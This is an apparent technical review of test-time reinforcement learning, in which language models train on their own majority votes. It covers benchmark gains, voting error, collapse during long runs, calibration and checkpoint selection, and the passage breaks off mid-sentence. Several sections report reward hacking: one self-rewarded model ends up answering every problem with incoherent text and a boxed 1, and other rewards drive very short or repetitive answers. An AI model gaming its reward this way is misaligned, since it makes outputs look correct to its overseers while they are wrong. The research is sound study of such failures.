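The best-known figure from this work is a 211% improvement relative to the starting score, from 12.9 to 40.2. By the same measure, Llama's gain of 5.4 points on AIME is a 117% improvement.

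The gains in mathematics are large, but three of the six models moved by less than two points on GPQA. Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 1.4 points there, or about three of the 198 questions. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. Most of these models started not far above that, so a majority vote among their answers contains little information about the right one.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, ran TTRL on instruction-tuned models. They reported the score of each model's final version, however low, because a user without labels can't tell when a model has started to get worse. On 1,351 mathematics questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rose from 72.4% to 76.1%. The 3-billion model fell from 53.6% to 46.0%, and the 1.5-billion model from 39.5% to 10.9%.

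### Low starting scores and a short token limit

Much of the gain on MATH-500 seems to come from a low starting score. TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 32.7% to 73.0%, but Alibaba had already released an instruction-tuned version of the same model, which scored 73.2% in Wang and colleagues' tests before any TTRL. Training that version with TTRL added about five points, bringing it to 77.9%. So TTRL brought the base model to about the level of the existing tuned one, which is useful when no tuned version exists.

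Weak mathematics probably doesn't fully explain the raw model's low scores. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty and found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest problems and 36.3% on medium-difficulty ones. Its responses were also longest on the easiest problems, averaging 2,339 tokens against a limit of 3,072. This pattern suggests that the model may have been failing to stop or to put its answer where the program looks. After training on the easiest problems, it averaged 624 tokens and scored 71.2% on them.

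The token limit can greatly affect a model's score. Zuo and colleagues quote results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model, under two limits and with no extra training. It scored 52.2% on MATH-500 with a limit of about 3,000 tokens and 77.4% with about 8,000. On AIME 2024, it scored 2.5% with the shorter limit and 20.0% with the longer one. A model can therefore gain many points under a short limit just by learning to finish sooner.

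This can't account for everything. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B had a limit of 32,768 tokens and still rose from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME, though only from 89.6% to 90.9% on MATH-500. The TTRL version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B also solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems, compared with 5 for the tuned version, when both chose the most likely token at each step.

AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. An accuracy of 40% on 30 problems has a 95% margin of error of up to about 18 points either way as an estimate of accuracy on similar problems. Sampling 16 responses per problem makes the score on these 30 more precise but doesn't remove the uncertainty from testing so few problems. The measured gain also depends on how tokens are chosen. With sampled responses, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on AIME rose from 7.7% to 15.8% after training, but with the most likely token chosen at each step, the model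 solved 6 of the 30 problems both before and after.

### Training on the questions that will be in the test

TTRL trains the model on the test questions without the correct answers, much as a student might study an exam paper a week early without the answer key. Its headline results show how well the model can do on those particular sets of 30, 83, 500 and 198 questions, and may be a weaker guide to how well it would do on new ones.

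Test labels could also influence the result through the settings, if someone chose a temperature or a stopping point by its test accuracy. Zuo and colleagues used a sampling temperature of 1.0 for some models and 0.6 for others, varied the number of passes by benchmark, and showed two settings that failed on AIME 2024. To decide when to stop, they suggest measures that need no labels, such as the vote share of the most common answer.

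A result that holds only for a fixed set of questions is still useful to someone who has 500 unanswered questions and wants the best answers to them. That person could instead take a majority vote over the untrained model's responses. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich et al., 2026) compared the two methods for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. A vote over 16 responses scored 19.2% on AIME, 49.4% on AMC and 65.0% on MATH-500, while a single response after TTRL scored 15.8%, 48.9% and 73.0%. Training was clearly better only on MATH-500. It also needs far more computation at the start, because 64 responses on each of 80 passes comes to 5,120 responses per AIME question. That computation is easier to justify if the trained model goes on to answer many new questions with one response each, but then its accuracy on new questions matters most.

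Zuo and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark and testing it on the others, and its accuracy rose on all of them. Liao and colleagues give figures for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, in percent:

| TTRL training questions | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 28.6 | 32.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.8 | 42.9 | 65.5 |
| AMC | 11.5 | 48.9 | 66.6 |
| MATH-500 | 10.8 | 43.2 | 73.0 |

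Training on the 30 AIME problems raised the MATH-500 score by 32.8 points, compared with 40.3 points from training on MATH-500 itself. About four-fifths of the gain therefore didn't require seeing the test questions, which is good evidence that the model wasn't just memorising its answers to them. It is less clear what the model did learn. It would be surprising if 30 problems without answers taught it that much mathematics, but a habit of finishing in time and stating the answer properly would carry over to any problem set. Training on MATH-500 raised the AIME score by 3.1 points, compared with 8.1 from training on AIME itself, though this difference is only one or two problems.

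### Two kinds of voting error

A vote can be wrong because the model usually gives the wrong answer, or because an unlucky sample makes a less common answer win. Wang and colleagues call the first population-majority bias and the second finite-rollout variation (a rollout is one sampled response). They analyse a question with two possible answers, on which the model is right with probability ρ and takes an odd number of samples, m. The population majority is the answer that would win with unlimited samples. Let B be 1 if that answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let V be the chance that the vote over m samples differs from it. Then

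chance that the vote is wrong = B + (1 − 2B) × V

and V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

With ρ = 0.6 and 65 samples, the exponent is −2 × 65 × 0.01 = −1.3, so V is at most 27.3%. Its exact value is 5.10%, the binomial probability of getting 32 or fewer right answers out of 65. The table shows the results for more samples and for a model that is right only 40% of the time.

| Chance that one sample is right | Samples | Vote is wrong (exact) | Limit from the formula |
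|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 65 | 5.10% | at most 27.3% |
| 0.6 | 257 | 0.0593% | at most 0.586% |
| 0.4 | 65 | 94.9% | at least 72.7% |
| 0.4 | 257 | 99.94% | at least 99.41% |

Extra samples make the vote more stable in both cases, but when ρ is 0.4 the vote settles on the wrong answer. Suppose a benchmark has 70 questions with ρ = 0.6 and 30 with ρ = 0.4. One sample per question gets 54% right on average, and a vote over 65 samples gets 68%. A vote over 257 samples gets 70%, and adding more samples would not raise accuracy above that.

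Most real questions have more than two possible answers, so a right answer can win with less than half the votes. Some questions have several right answers, and voting rewards only one of them. In *MS-TTRL*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that on puzzles about reconstructing 3D structures, models trained with TTRL came close to perfect accuracy in several settings by repeating the same solution. With TTRL, Qwen3-8B found only 9% of the valid solutions, but it found 57% when it checked each distinct solution itself and earned extra reward for rare ones that passed.

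#### Why the samples cannot reveal the bias

As with Models A and B, the samples look the same whether the most common answer is right or wrong. Suppose a model answers X in 154 of 257 samples and Y in the other 103. If X is right, ρ is about 0.6, and if Y is right, ρ is about 0.4, but the probability of this exact sequence of samples is 0.6¹⁵⁴ × 0.4¹⁰³ in both cases. Drawing more samples would not show which answer is right, so only outside evidence can settle the question.

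Wang and colleagues show how misleading the vote share can be. As they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025, the average share of votes for the winning answer rose to nearly 100%, but almost none of the winning answers were right.

They therefore designed their own training method to deal only with unlucky samples, by making smaller changes to the model when the vote is close. The method matched or beat the best of three other label-free methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, including two in which every method collapsed. On AMC, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct reached 55.9% with this method and 53.7% with TTRL.

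### How a model can overtake its own vote

If voting can't correct a wrong majority, training on votes should at best make a model as accurate as its starting vote. He et al. proved a version of this. In their analysis, an ideal update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a fixed factor. With a factor of 1.5, a majority answer that starts at 40% probability rises to 50%, then 60%, then 69%, whether it is right or wrong. If the majority answer never changes, the model ends up giving it every time.

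TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 above the model's original majority-vote score. Before training, its maj@64 was 66.4%. Afterwards, it scored 83.4% with a single response and 85.2% with a majority vote. The 18.8-point gain in the vote means that the majority answer changed from wrong to right on at least 94 of the 500 questions. Some of these changes may again come from responses that now finish within the token limit.

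Zuo and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the majority vote is repeated as the model improves, so the labels improve too. This describes the process but doesn't explain how the first wrong majority gets corrected. The second, which they call a "lucky hit", is that a wrong pseudo-label still gives the correct reward of 0 to every response with a different wrong answer. Suppose that out of 100 responses, 16 give the winning wrong answer, 5 give the right answer, and 79 give various other wrong answers. Those 79 correctly get 0, so 79% of the rewards are right although the label is wrong. At the start of training on AIME, 37% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pseudo-labels were right, but 92% of its rewards were.

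The 92% reward accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because only about 13% of the model's responses were correct. A rule that gave every response a reward of 0 would have been about 87% accurate and would have taught the model nothing. Even with lucky hits, when the pseudo-label is wrong, every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer.

#### Wrong labels that cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, give a more convincing explanation. All questions share the same weights, and each update adds up the changes from a whole batch of questions. In their measurements on three models, with 64 to 128 questions per batch, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the rest came from the other questions. In one batch of 256, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, yet to a first approximation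 the update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

This works if the wrong labels push the model in unrelated directions. With B questions in a batch, the useful changes the questions share grow in proportion to B, while unrelated errors partly cancel and grow only as √B. Quadrupling the batch therefore halves the errors relative to the useful changes. Errors that push in the same direction also grow in proportion to B, so a larger batch doesn't reduce their relative size.

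Wilson and colleagues corrupted true labels and measured how closely the direction of the resulting update matched that of the correct one. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and a negative value means opposed. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the value at about 1. Flipping the same share by response length, so that the longest right answers lost their reward and the shortest wrong ones gained one, cut it to 0.29. Flipping 31% by length cut it to −0.13. Majority voting gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of responses and scored 0.997, so its errors behaved like random ones.

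They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on votes over a separate set of problems, which makes MATH-500 a nearly clean held-out test. Of the 66 hardest-level problems on which the majority had been wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 updates, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Single-response accuracy on all of MATH-500 rose by 23.7 points, close to the 26.2-point gain from training with true labels. Majority-vote accuracy rose much less, from 74.7% to 77.2%, whereas training with true labels raised it to 84.5%. The two kinds of labels therefore produced different models, even though their updates pointed in nearly the same direction at each step.

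The explanation fits TTRL on AIME less well. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the useful changes start to dominate at around 40 to 50 questions per batch, but AIME has only 30. They also warn that errors can build up when training repeats the same questions, and TTRL went through AIME 80 times. Their training experiments used only one Qwen model, and Qwen models can improve even when the rewards are unrelated to correctness.

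He and colleagues saw training on some problems improve answers to others, though on a very small scale. They repeated their single-problem training on six problems for which the model's most confident response was usually wrong. Two other problems nevertheless went from wrong to right. When the model had trained on those two directly, its most confident responses had usually been right, so training on the other problems may only have made it more likely to give answers it already favoured.

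### Checking the vote with a tool

When the model makes the same error on many questions, the loop needs evidence from outside the vote. Liao and colleagues get it by running code. A second small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, turns each response's working into a short Python program, and the response counts as verified if the program's output matches the response's answer. A verified response gets five votes and any other response gets one. If ten unverified responses give the same wrong answer and four responses, two of them verified, give the right answer, the right answer wins by 12 votes to 10. The rest of the training is the same as in TTRL.

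Compared with plain TTRL, verified voting raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score after training from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME, from 48.9% to 50.9% on AMC and from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. The AIME gain is only one and a half problems, but verified voting did better than plain TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The second model, which did the checking, scores only 1.7% on AIME by itself, so it is unlikely to have supplied the answers. When the model being trained did the checking itself, it reached 16.7% on AIME.

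The check was right on only about 73% of responses. Discarding every unverified response worked less well than giving verified ones extra votes, because it also threw away right answers. The program follows the response's own working, so it can repeat the response's mistakes. As with plain TTRL, voting without training may do just as well on a small set, since the untrained model matched the 20.8% on AIME with 16 responses and the same tool.

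The gain was much larger on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The second model wrote out each puzzle's logical constraints, and a solver program checked whether they could all be true together. On puzzles not used in training, the score was 52.1% for the starting model, 48.6% with TTRL and 78.5% with verified voting. A solver can settle such a puzzle completely once the constraints are right, which probably explains much of the difference.

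*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter check. The model writes eight responses, and the majority answer earns a reward only if Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, confirms it. If Lean can't confirm it, the responses that gave it receive a small penalty, and the other responses earn more if their answers agree with each other. The researchers trained on 7,500 mathematics problems and tested on different questions, which avoids TTRL's problem of training on the test questions.

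On Qwen2.5-7B, the average over nine benchmarks was 29.5% before training, 41.4% after training on plain votes and 43.9% after training with JURY-RL. Training with the true answers also gave 43.9%, but scored higher than JURY-RL on AIME 2024 (18.3% against 13.8%) and lower on the general questions of MMLU-Pro (45.1% against 50.0%). JURY-RL also beat plain voting on the two smaller models, by 2.8 and 0.9 points.

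Answers that Lean confirmed were right 84.5% of the time, compared with 75.9% for answers that a language-model judge accepted. Most of the remaining errors arise before Lean checks anything, when a model translates the question into a formal statement. Most of JURY-RL's gain on Qwen2.5-7B came from withholding rewards. A version that gave no reward at all when Lean couldn't confirm the answer averaged 43.2%.

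One comparison raises a doubt about the size of these gains. The researchers also tried a version that rewards the majority answer even when Lean can't confirm it. According to their formula, every response that matches the majority then earns 1, which is plain majority voting. Yet this version averaged 34.2% on Qwen2.5-7B, against 41.4% for plain voting. Either the two programs differed in some way that the formula doesn't show, or two runs of the same method can differ by seven points, nearly three times what JURY-RL gained.

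## What happens when the loop keeps running

The published TTRL runs ended after a fixed number of passes through a small set of questions. A deployed model could keep training on its own votes for as long as questions arrive. Computer vision researchers saw the effects that such continued training can have some years before language models had these loops.

### The earlier experience with image classifiers

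Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, let an image classifier adapt to blurred and noisy photographs without labels. The loop lowered the entropy of the classifier's predictions, a measure of how widely they spread over the possible classes:

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of class c. A prediction of 50% cat and 50% dog has an entropy of 0.69, one of 90% and 10% has 0.33, and a certain prediction has 0. After each batch of images, Tent adjusted less than 1% of the weights to bring the entropy down. On ImageNet-C, a standard set of corrupted photographs, it cut the error rate to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for a simpler method that only re-estimated the classifier's normalisation statistics.

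The paper also pointed out that the easiest way to lower the entropy of one prediction is to put all the probability on the class that is already ahead. Tent relied on sharing weights across the images in a batch to prevent this, but that didn't always work. When Tent adapted a classifier of handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, the error rate rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

Early tests of such methods reset the model to its original weights for every new type of corruption. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) removed that reset in *RDumb* and used streams of 7.5 million images in which one corruption gradually gives way to another, as when fog turns to rain. On the easiest streams, the unadapted classifier got 34.1% of images right, while the same classifier adapted with Tent got 3.9%. All but one of the published methods they tested eventually did worse than no adaptation.

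Their own method restored the original weights every 1,000 updates. It used the same loss as an earlier method called ETA, so comparing the two nearly isolates the effect of the resets. On the medium streams, ETA scored 1.1%, the method with resets scored 38.9%, and the unadapted classifier scored 17.3%.

Work since 2023 has refined the idea. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the model when its predictions start to drift, which adds 2 to 3 points over resetting at fixed intervals. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) criticizes fixed resets because accuracy drops sharply after each one and the interval is another setting to choose.

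### Training on majority votes for longer

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues used essentially the same reward as TTRL, but with larger training sets and separate test problems. They call the method self-rewarded training. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 responses to each of 16 problems. They also trained another copy of the model on the true answers.

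When trained on 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset, or on 919 old AIME problems, the self-rewarded copy of the model matched the labelled copy's best scores on newer competitions. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 competition problems, the self-rewarded copy's test accuracy rose at first, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while the copy trained with true answers kept improving. At 16 problems a step, the self-rewarded copy had seen fewer than 10,000 problems by the peak, so the fall began before the end of its first pass through the set.

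The self-reward jumped at about the same time that accuracy collapsed, and so did the KL divergence from the starting model, which measures how far the token probabilities have moved. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with a string of incoherent text followed by a boxed 1. This earns the maximum reward because the reward depends only on whether the model's answers match each other, and they are all 1.

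The collapse occurred with more than one model and dataset. Qwen3-14B-Base also collapsed on DAPO, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed on MATH when training continued beyond two passes.

### The sharpening theorem

Part of this follows from the theorem by He and colleagues in which each ideal update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a fixed factor. Training maximises the expected reward minus b times the KL divergence from the current model, where b sets the penalty for moving away. The best solution multiplies the probability of each response by e^(reward/b) and then rescales everything to add up to 1. Under majority voting the reward is 1 or 0, so if the majority answer has probability p, its new probability is

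p′ = p e^(1/b) / (p e^(1/b) + 1 − p)

Take p = 0.4 and e^(1/b) = 2:

- Round 1: 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.571
- Round 2: 1.143 / (1.143 + 0.429) = 0.727
- Round 3: 1.455 / (1.455 + 0.273) = 0.842

After ten rounds, p is above 0.998. By the theorem, p approaches 1 geometrically if the majority answer never changes and every update raises p.

These conditions are a little too weak for the conclusion. A probability can rise at every step and still level off at 0.7, and the geometric rate applies to the ideal update, while a real training step goes only part of the way. But the direction fits the 25 single-problem runs described earlier, where the default answer went from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one.

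The theorem applies to one question at a time, so it explains how a model becomes certain of a wrong answer but not why it would give the same answer to thousands of different questions.

### Five rewards and how they failed

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards that need no labels, tuning the settings separately for each. Accuracy rose and then fell with all five rewards, but the failures looked different.

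| Reward | What earns a high score | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Giving the most common answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Gradual decline |
| Probability | A high product of the token probabilities | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy over the tokens | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the tokens | Repetition |

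The last three failures follow from the arithmetic. A solution of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.98, has a total probability of 0.018. A bare answer of 10 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of 0.35, so when total probability is the reward, the bare answer gets about 20 times as much even though each of its tokens is less probable. Averaging the log-probability over the tokens removes this preference for short answers but rewards repetition. If a solution has 100 tokens with probability 0.8, its average log-probability is −0.22. Adding 300 tokens of a repeated phrase, each with probability 0.99, raises the average to −0.06.

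He and colleagues tested whether better settings would prevent the collapse by varying the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty for moving away from the starting model and the number of responses per question. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. When they combined the most stable choices, the collapse still came at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. They tested only one small model on one dataset, so the results don't show that collapse is inevitable, but the tuning makes a simple mistake in the set-up an unlikely explanation.

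### Why the number of problems matters

TTRL's own runs, on sets of 30 to 500 questions, mostly didn't collapse. He and colleagues tested the effect of dataset size by training for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 DAPO problems. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. Three repeats of the 32- and 512-problem runs, with different random seeds, gave the same results. The model trained on 32 problems also moved about half as far from its starting point as the one trained on 512.

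When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, accuracy rose and stayed up, both there and on AIME 2024. Their explanation is that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing how it treats others, and they conclude that test-time training is a safe use of these rewards. Shafayat and colleagues similarly suggest that the votes on 30 AIME problems soon become unanimous, after which they produce no further training signal.

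"Safe" here means only that the model doesn't break down. Another run used 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong. Accuracy on AIME and AMC still improved, but after 100 steps the majority answer was wrong on all 32. In test-time training, those would be the questions the user wanted answered.

#### A bias that all the problems share

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the role of size with a simplified model of N yes-or-no problems. Problem i has a score

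z(i) = u(i) + λv

A positive score means yes, a negative score means no, and a score further from zero means more confidence. The number u(i) is specific to problem i, while v is shared by all the problems and represents anything that shifts every answer the same way, such as a general tendency to answer 1. The constant λ sets how strong the effect of v is.

With three-sample votes, training pushes a problem's score by an average of F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of yes. The push is towards yes when p is above one half and towards no when it is below. Each u(i) receives only its own problem's push, a 1/N share of the training, while v adds up the pushes from all N problems.

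If half the problems lean towards yes and half towards no, the pushes on v cancel. Random sampling will sooner or later tip v slightly, say towards yes. While the problems are undecided, with p between about 0.21 and 0.79, their responses to the tip reinforce it and v grows. Once they are more confident than that, they damp it. So the outcome depends on whether the problems settle on their own answers before v overwhelms them, and with more problems, each one takes longer to settle. Collapse sets in above roughly

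N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln(F*/F₀))

where δ is the size of the initial tip, F₀ is the push at the starting level of confidence, and F* is the largest possible push, about 0.096.

In simulations with λ = 0.1 and a starting probability of 0.62 for each problem's preferred answer, the threshold was 536 problems. Well above it, the self-reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, because every problem ended up with the same answer. The similarity to He and colleagues' threshold, somewhere between 128 and 512, is not evidence for the theory, because the simulated threshold depends on λ. Ding did not measure λ in a pretrained language model, and doubling it cuts the threshold to roughly a quarter.

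An experiment on a small Transformer trained to pick which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum supports the mechanism more directly. Ding built a version in which a shift common to all inputs cancels out, and it never collapsed. Restoring the common shift brought the collapse back. Forecasts of collapse based on the initial network were much less successful. They were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse, and one configuration with a predicted risk of almost zero collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

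Ding also tried a bonus for keeping yes and no answers balanced across the batch. The bonus stopped the network from giving the same answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network settled on another rule unrelated to the task. A monitor that only checks for identical answers would not detect this failure.

In Wilson and colleagues' account of majority voting, the errors largely cancel. In Ding's model, a small common error accumulates over all the problems.

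### What happens to the model's confidence

Once a model is fully sharpened, agreement no longer helps reveal its mistakes. A user could ask the model to state its confidence instead, but training can distort that too.

The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, then averages the gap between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Suppose a model is 90% confident in 60 answers, of which 42 are right, and 50% confident in 40 answers, of which 20 are right. The gaps are 20 points and zero, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 20 = 12 points.

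*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) followed three common self-improvement methods over repeated rounds and found that overconfidence grew, leaving a large calibration error. Calibrating the model after self-improvement removed much of the error.

Wrong pseudo-labels are only part of the cause. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers also harms calibration, since a reward of 1 or 0 doesn't penalise a confident guess. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that overconfidence is a structural consequence of rewarding whole responses in this way. *Beyond Binary Rewards* adds a penalty to the reward:

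reward = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.04 at 20%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards and found that models trained for correctness alone were the most overconfident, while penalties of this kind gave well-calibrated ones.

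The obvious substitute for a label is to set z to 1 when the answer matches the majority. *TTCL* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests this and an alternative that uses the vote share. If 20 of 32 responses give the same answer, the alternative trains each of the 20 to state a confidence of 62.5%. The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy in percent, then its calibration error in points, before and after training on each benchmark's unlabelled questions. Natural Questions and HotpotQA test factual knowledge.

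| Benchmark | Before | Trained on majority match | Trained on vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | 62.8 / 33.8 | 72.5 / 24.9 | 80.6 / 16.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 21.7 / 75.3 | 31.3 / 45.0 | 30.8 / 12.0 |
| Natural Questions | 9.6 / 87.3 | 15.5 / 75.1 | 14.8 / 19.0 |
| HotpotQA | 12.8 / 82.2 | 14.0 / 84.7 | 15.3 / 33.0 |

The model was initially badly overconfident. Training on the majority match reduced its calibration error on three of the four benchmarks but still left errors of 45 to 85 points on the hard ones. Training also tended to make confidence less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC, which measures this separation, fell in six of the eight cases across two Qwen3 models and these four benchmarks. This would weaken any gate that uses confidence to decide which answers to revise.

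Vote shares worked much better. The clearest example is Llama-3.1-8B on AIME 2025, where it got every answer wrong both before and after training. When every answer is wrong, the calibration error equals the average confidence, so the model's average confidence fell from 85% to 11%. Its stated confidence became a much better warning that its answers were wrong, even though it solved no more problems.

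The vote shares come from the same model, so more agreement could still raise the confidence targets, which would in turn increase agreement until the model was certain of one wrong answer. To prevent this, the method stores the starting model's vote shares and moves them only 1% towards the current ones after each pass. After 50 passes, 61% of the target would still come from the starting model, so the method works partly by limiting how much the loop can change its own targets.

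The paper also proves that its training objective differs from the ideal one by at most 2ε, where ε is the average gap between an answer's vote share and its true chance of being right. Estimating ε requires labels, and the bound is uninformative once ε reaches 0.5 because both objectives lie between 0 and 1.

### Ways to stop the decline

The simplest remedy is to stop the loop before accuracy collapses. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of DAPO, or about 174 labelled problems, and stopped when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets was also close to its best at that point. A set of that size is easily large enough to detect a collapse, but too small to reliably rank checkpoints whose accuracy differs by a few points.

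Stopping after a fixed number of steps would need no labels, but the right number varies too much between models. He et al. saw one Llama base model fail by step 40 and a Qwen base model by step 200, while a Qwen model that had learned from reasoning examples remained stable throughout. A sudden jump in self-reward is one warning sign that needs no labels, though a gradual decline may not produce one. Another is a change in the flip rate, which *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks. The flip rate is the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next.

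Shafayat and colleagues also tried two changes to the training. First, they took all the pseudo-labels from the starting model and never updated them. Training stayed stable, and accuracy was about the same as with labels updated as the model changed. Second, they trained only on the easiest third of DAPO, where a problem could count as easy if the starting model's votes agreed. Training did not collapse over three passes through that third, and accuracy was comparable to training on the whole set with true answers. But that is about as much training as one pass over the whole set, and the researchers accept that a longer run might still collapse.

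#### Checking the grader against known answers

*TEMPO* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the vote with a critic, a second model that estimates the chance that a response is correct. Both models first train on DAPO's labelled problems. The method then alternates between two steps. In one, the main model answers unlabelled test questions and learns from the critic's scores. In the other, the critic scores the main model's new responses to labelled problems and corrects its errors.

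The second step was essential for long runs. When the critic stayed fixed after its initial training, accuracy kept up at first but levelled off after about 100 rounds, presumably because the main model had begun to write responses unlike those the critic had learned to score. More training on the labelled problems alone brought almost no further gain.

The models were trained on AIME 2024 and two other sets of test questions. AIME 2026 and OlymMath, a set of olympiad problems, were not used in training. The figures are average accuracy in percent.

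| Model | AIME 2024 (in training) | AIME 2026 (held out) | OlymMath (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMO3-7B, start | 33.0 | 26.7 | 18.9 |
| with TTRL | 40.8 | 22.8 | 18.9 |
| with TEMPO | 51.1 | 30.1 | 23.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, start | 26.3 | 21.9 | 15.0 |
| with TTRL | 29.0 | 13.8 | 11.4 |
| with TEMPO | 42.7 | 24.2 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, start | 42.3 | 38.1 | 24.2 |
| with TTRL | 53.1 | 31.7 | 18.3 |
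| with TEMPO | 65.8 | 38.8 | 25.8 |

TEMPO gained 16 to 24 points on AIME 2024 but only 0.7 to 4.6 points on the held-out sets, which means that much of the improvement is limited to the questions used in training. The smallest held-out gain, 0.7 points on AIME 2026, is about a fifth of one problem.

TTRL lowered held-out accuracy in five of the six comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that test-time training is safe, or with the earlier results in which TTRL on one benchmark improved the others. The starting models may explain the difference. The TEMPO experiments used models already trained by reinforcement learning with true answers, so these models had probably made the easy gains from finishing in time and formatting answers properly. That left mostly sharpening for TTRL. Qwen3-8B's pass@8 on AIME 2024 dropped from 53.0% to 30.0%, barely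 above its single-sample accuracy of 29.0%.

The paper's table contains at least one apparent error. For another label-free method, it gives an average accuracy of 32.3% and a pass@8 of 26.7% on the same problems, but pass@8 can't be lower than average accuracy if both come from the same samples. The pattern across the three models doesn't depend on that entry.

A self-check can also remain reliable when the task makes checking easy. He et al. had Qwen3 models combine given numbers into an expression that reaches a target, then judge whether they had succeeded. The training set had 4,000 problems, well above the size at which voting collapsed. The self-check's accuracy dipped around step 200 and recovered, while true performance kept rising. The instruction-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model's performance rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base version improved with only one of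 two wordings of the checking prompt.

#### Using the collapse as a measurement

He and colleagues also found that the collapse can help in choosing which model to train. They let a model train on its own votes and recorded the step at which fewer than 1% of its rewards matched the true ones. Across seven models, those that took longer to reach that point also gained more from ordinary training with true answers. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, the seven took between 14 and 195 steps. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training runs.

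They say that this test requires no true answers, but their definition contradicts that, because finding the step at which rewards stop matching the true ones requires knowing the true ones. The collapse might be detectable from the self-reward instead, but that would be a different measure. The test also ranks models before training, and the operator of a running loop can't use it to decide when to stop.

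### Labels that enter through the choice of checkpoint

A label-free method can end up relying on labels when researchers choose which checkpoint to report. Suppose accuracy starts at 30%, peaks at 45% and ends at 10%. If the researchers use the test answers to pick the best checkpoint, they report a gain of 15 points, but a user who has no labels and runs the same method to the end loses 20 points.

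The weight updates used no labels. Choosing one checkpoint out of 16 conveys at most four bits of information (log₂ 16 = 4), but it makes a 35-point difference in this example. Because accuracy often rises and then falls, even a rough idea of where it peaks can matter more than everything else in the method.

Shafayat and colleagues report that self-rewarded training roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy on all three training sets. On DAPO, this figure is the peak accuracy during training. They say so and recommend using a labelled validation set to find the peak, which makes the procedure lightly supervised. Wang and colleagues avoided having to find a peak in their TTRL runs by reporting the final checkpoint.

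Choosing settings raises the same issue, because finding a temperature or batch size that delays the collapse means comparing accuracies, which requires labels. The tuning in He et al. does little to weaken their main argument, because they were trying to prevent the collapse and failed. In a paper that claimed a gain, the same tuning would make the result look better than it was. Press et al. report choosing their reset interval on types of corruption kept apart from the main tests, which still uses labels but doesn't fit the interval to the test answers.

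If a method uses labels to choose when to stop, it should also be compared with other methods that use the same labels. Someone with 174 labelled problems could use them to choose between prompts, to decide whether a majority vote is worth the extra compute, or to train the model directly.

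## Gains that appear even when the reward is random

Majority votes are often wrong, but they carry some information about the right answer. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried rewards that carry less, down to a coin toss. They trained models with GRPO on a set of mathematics problems called DeepScaleR, and changed only the rule that decides which responses earn a reward of 1:

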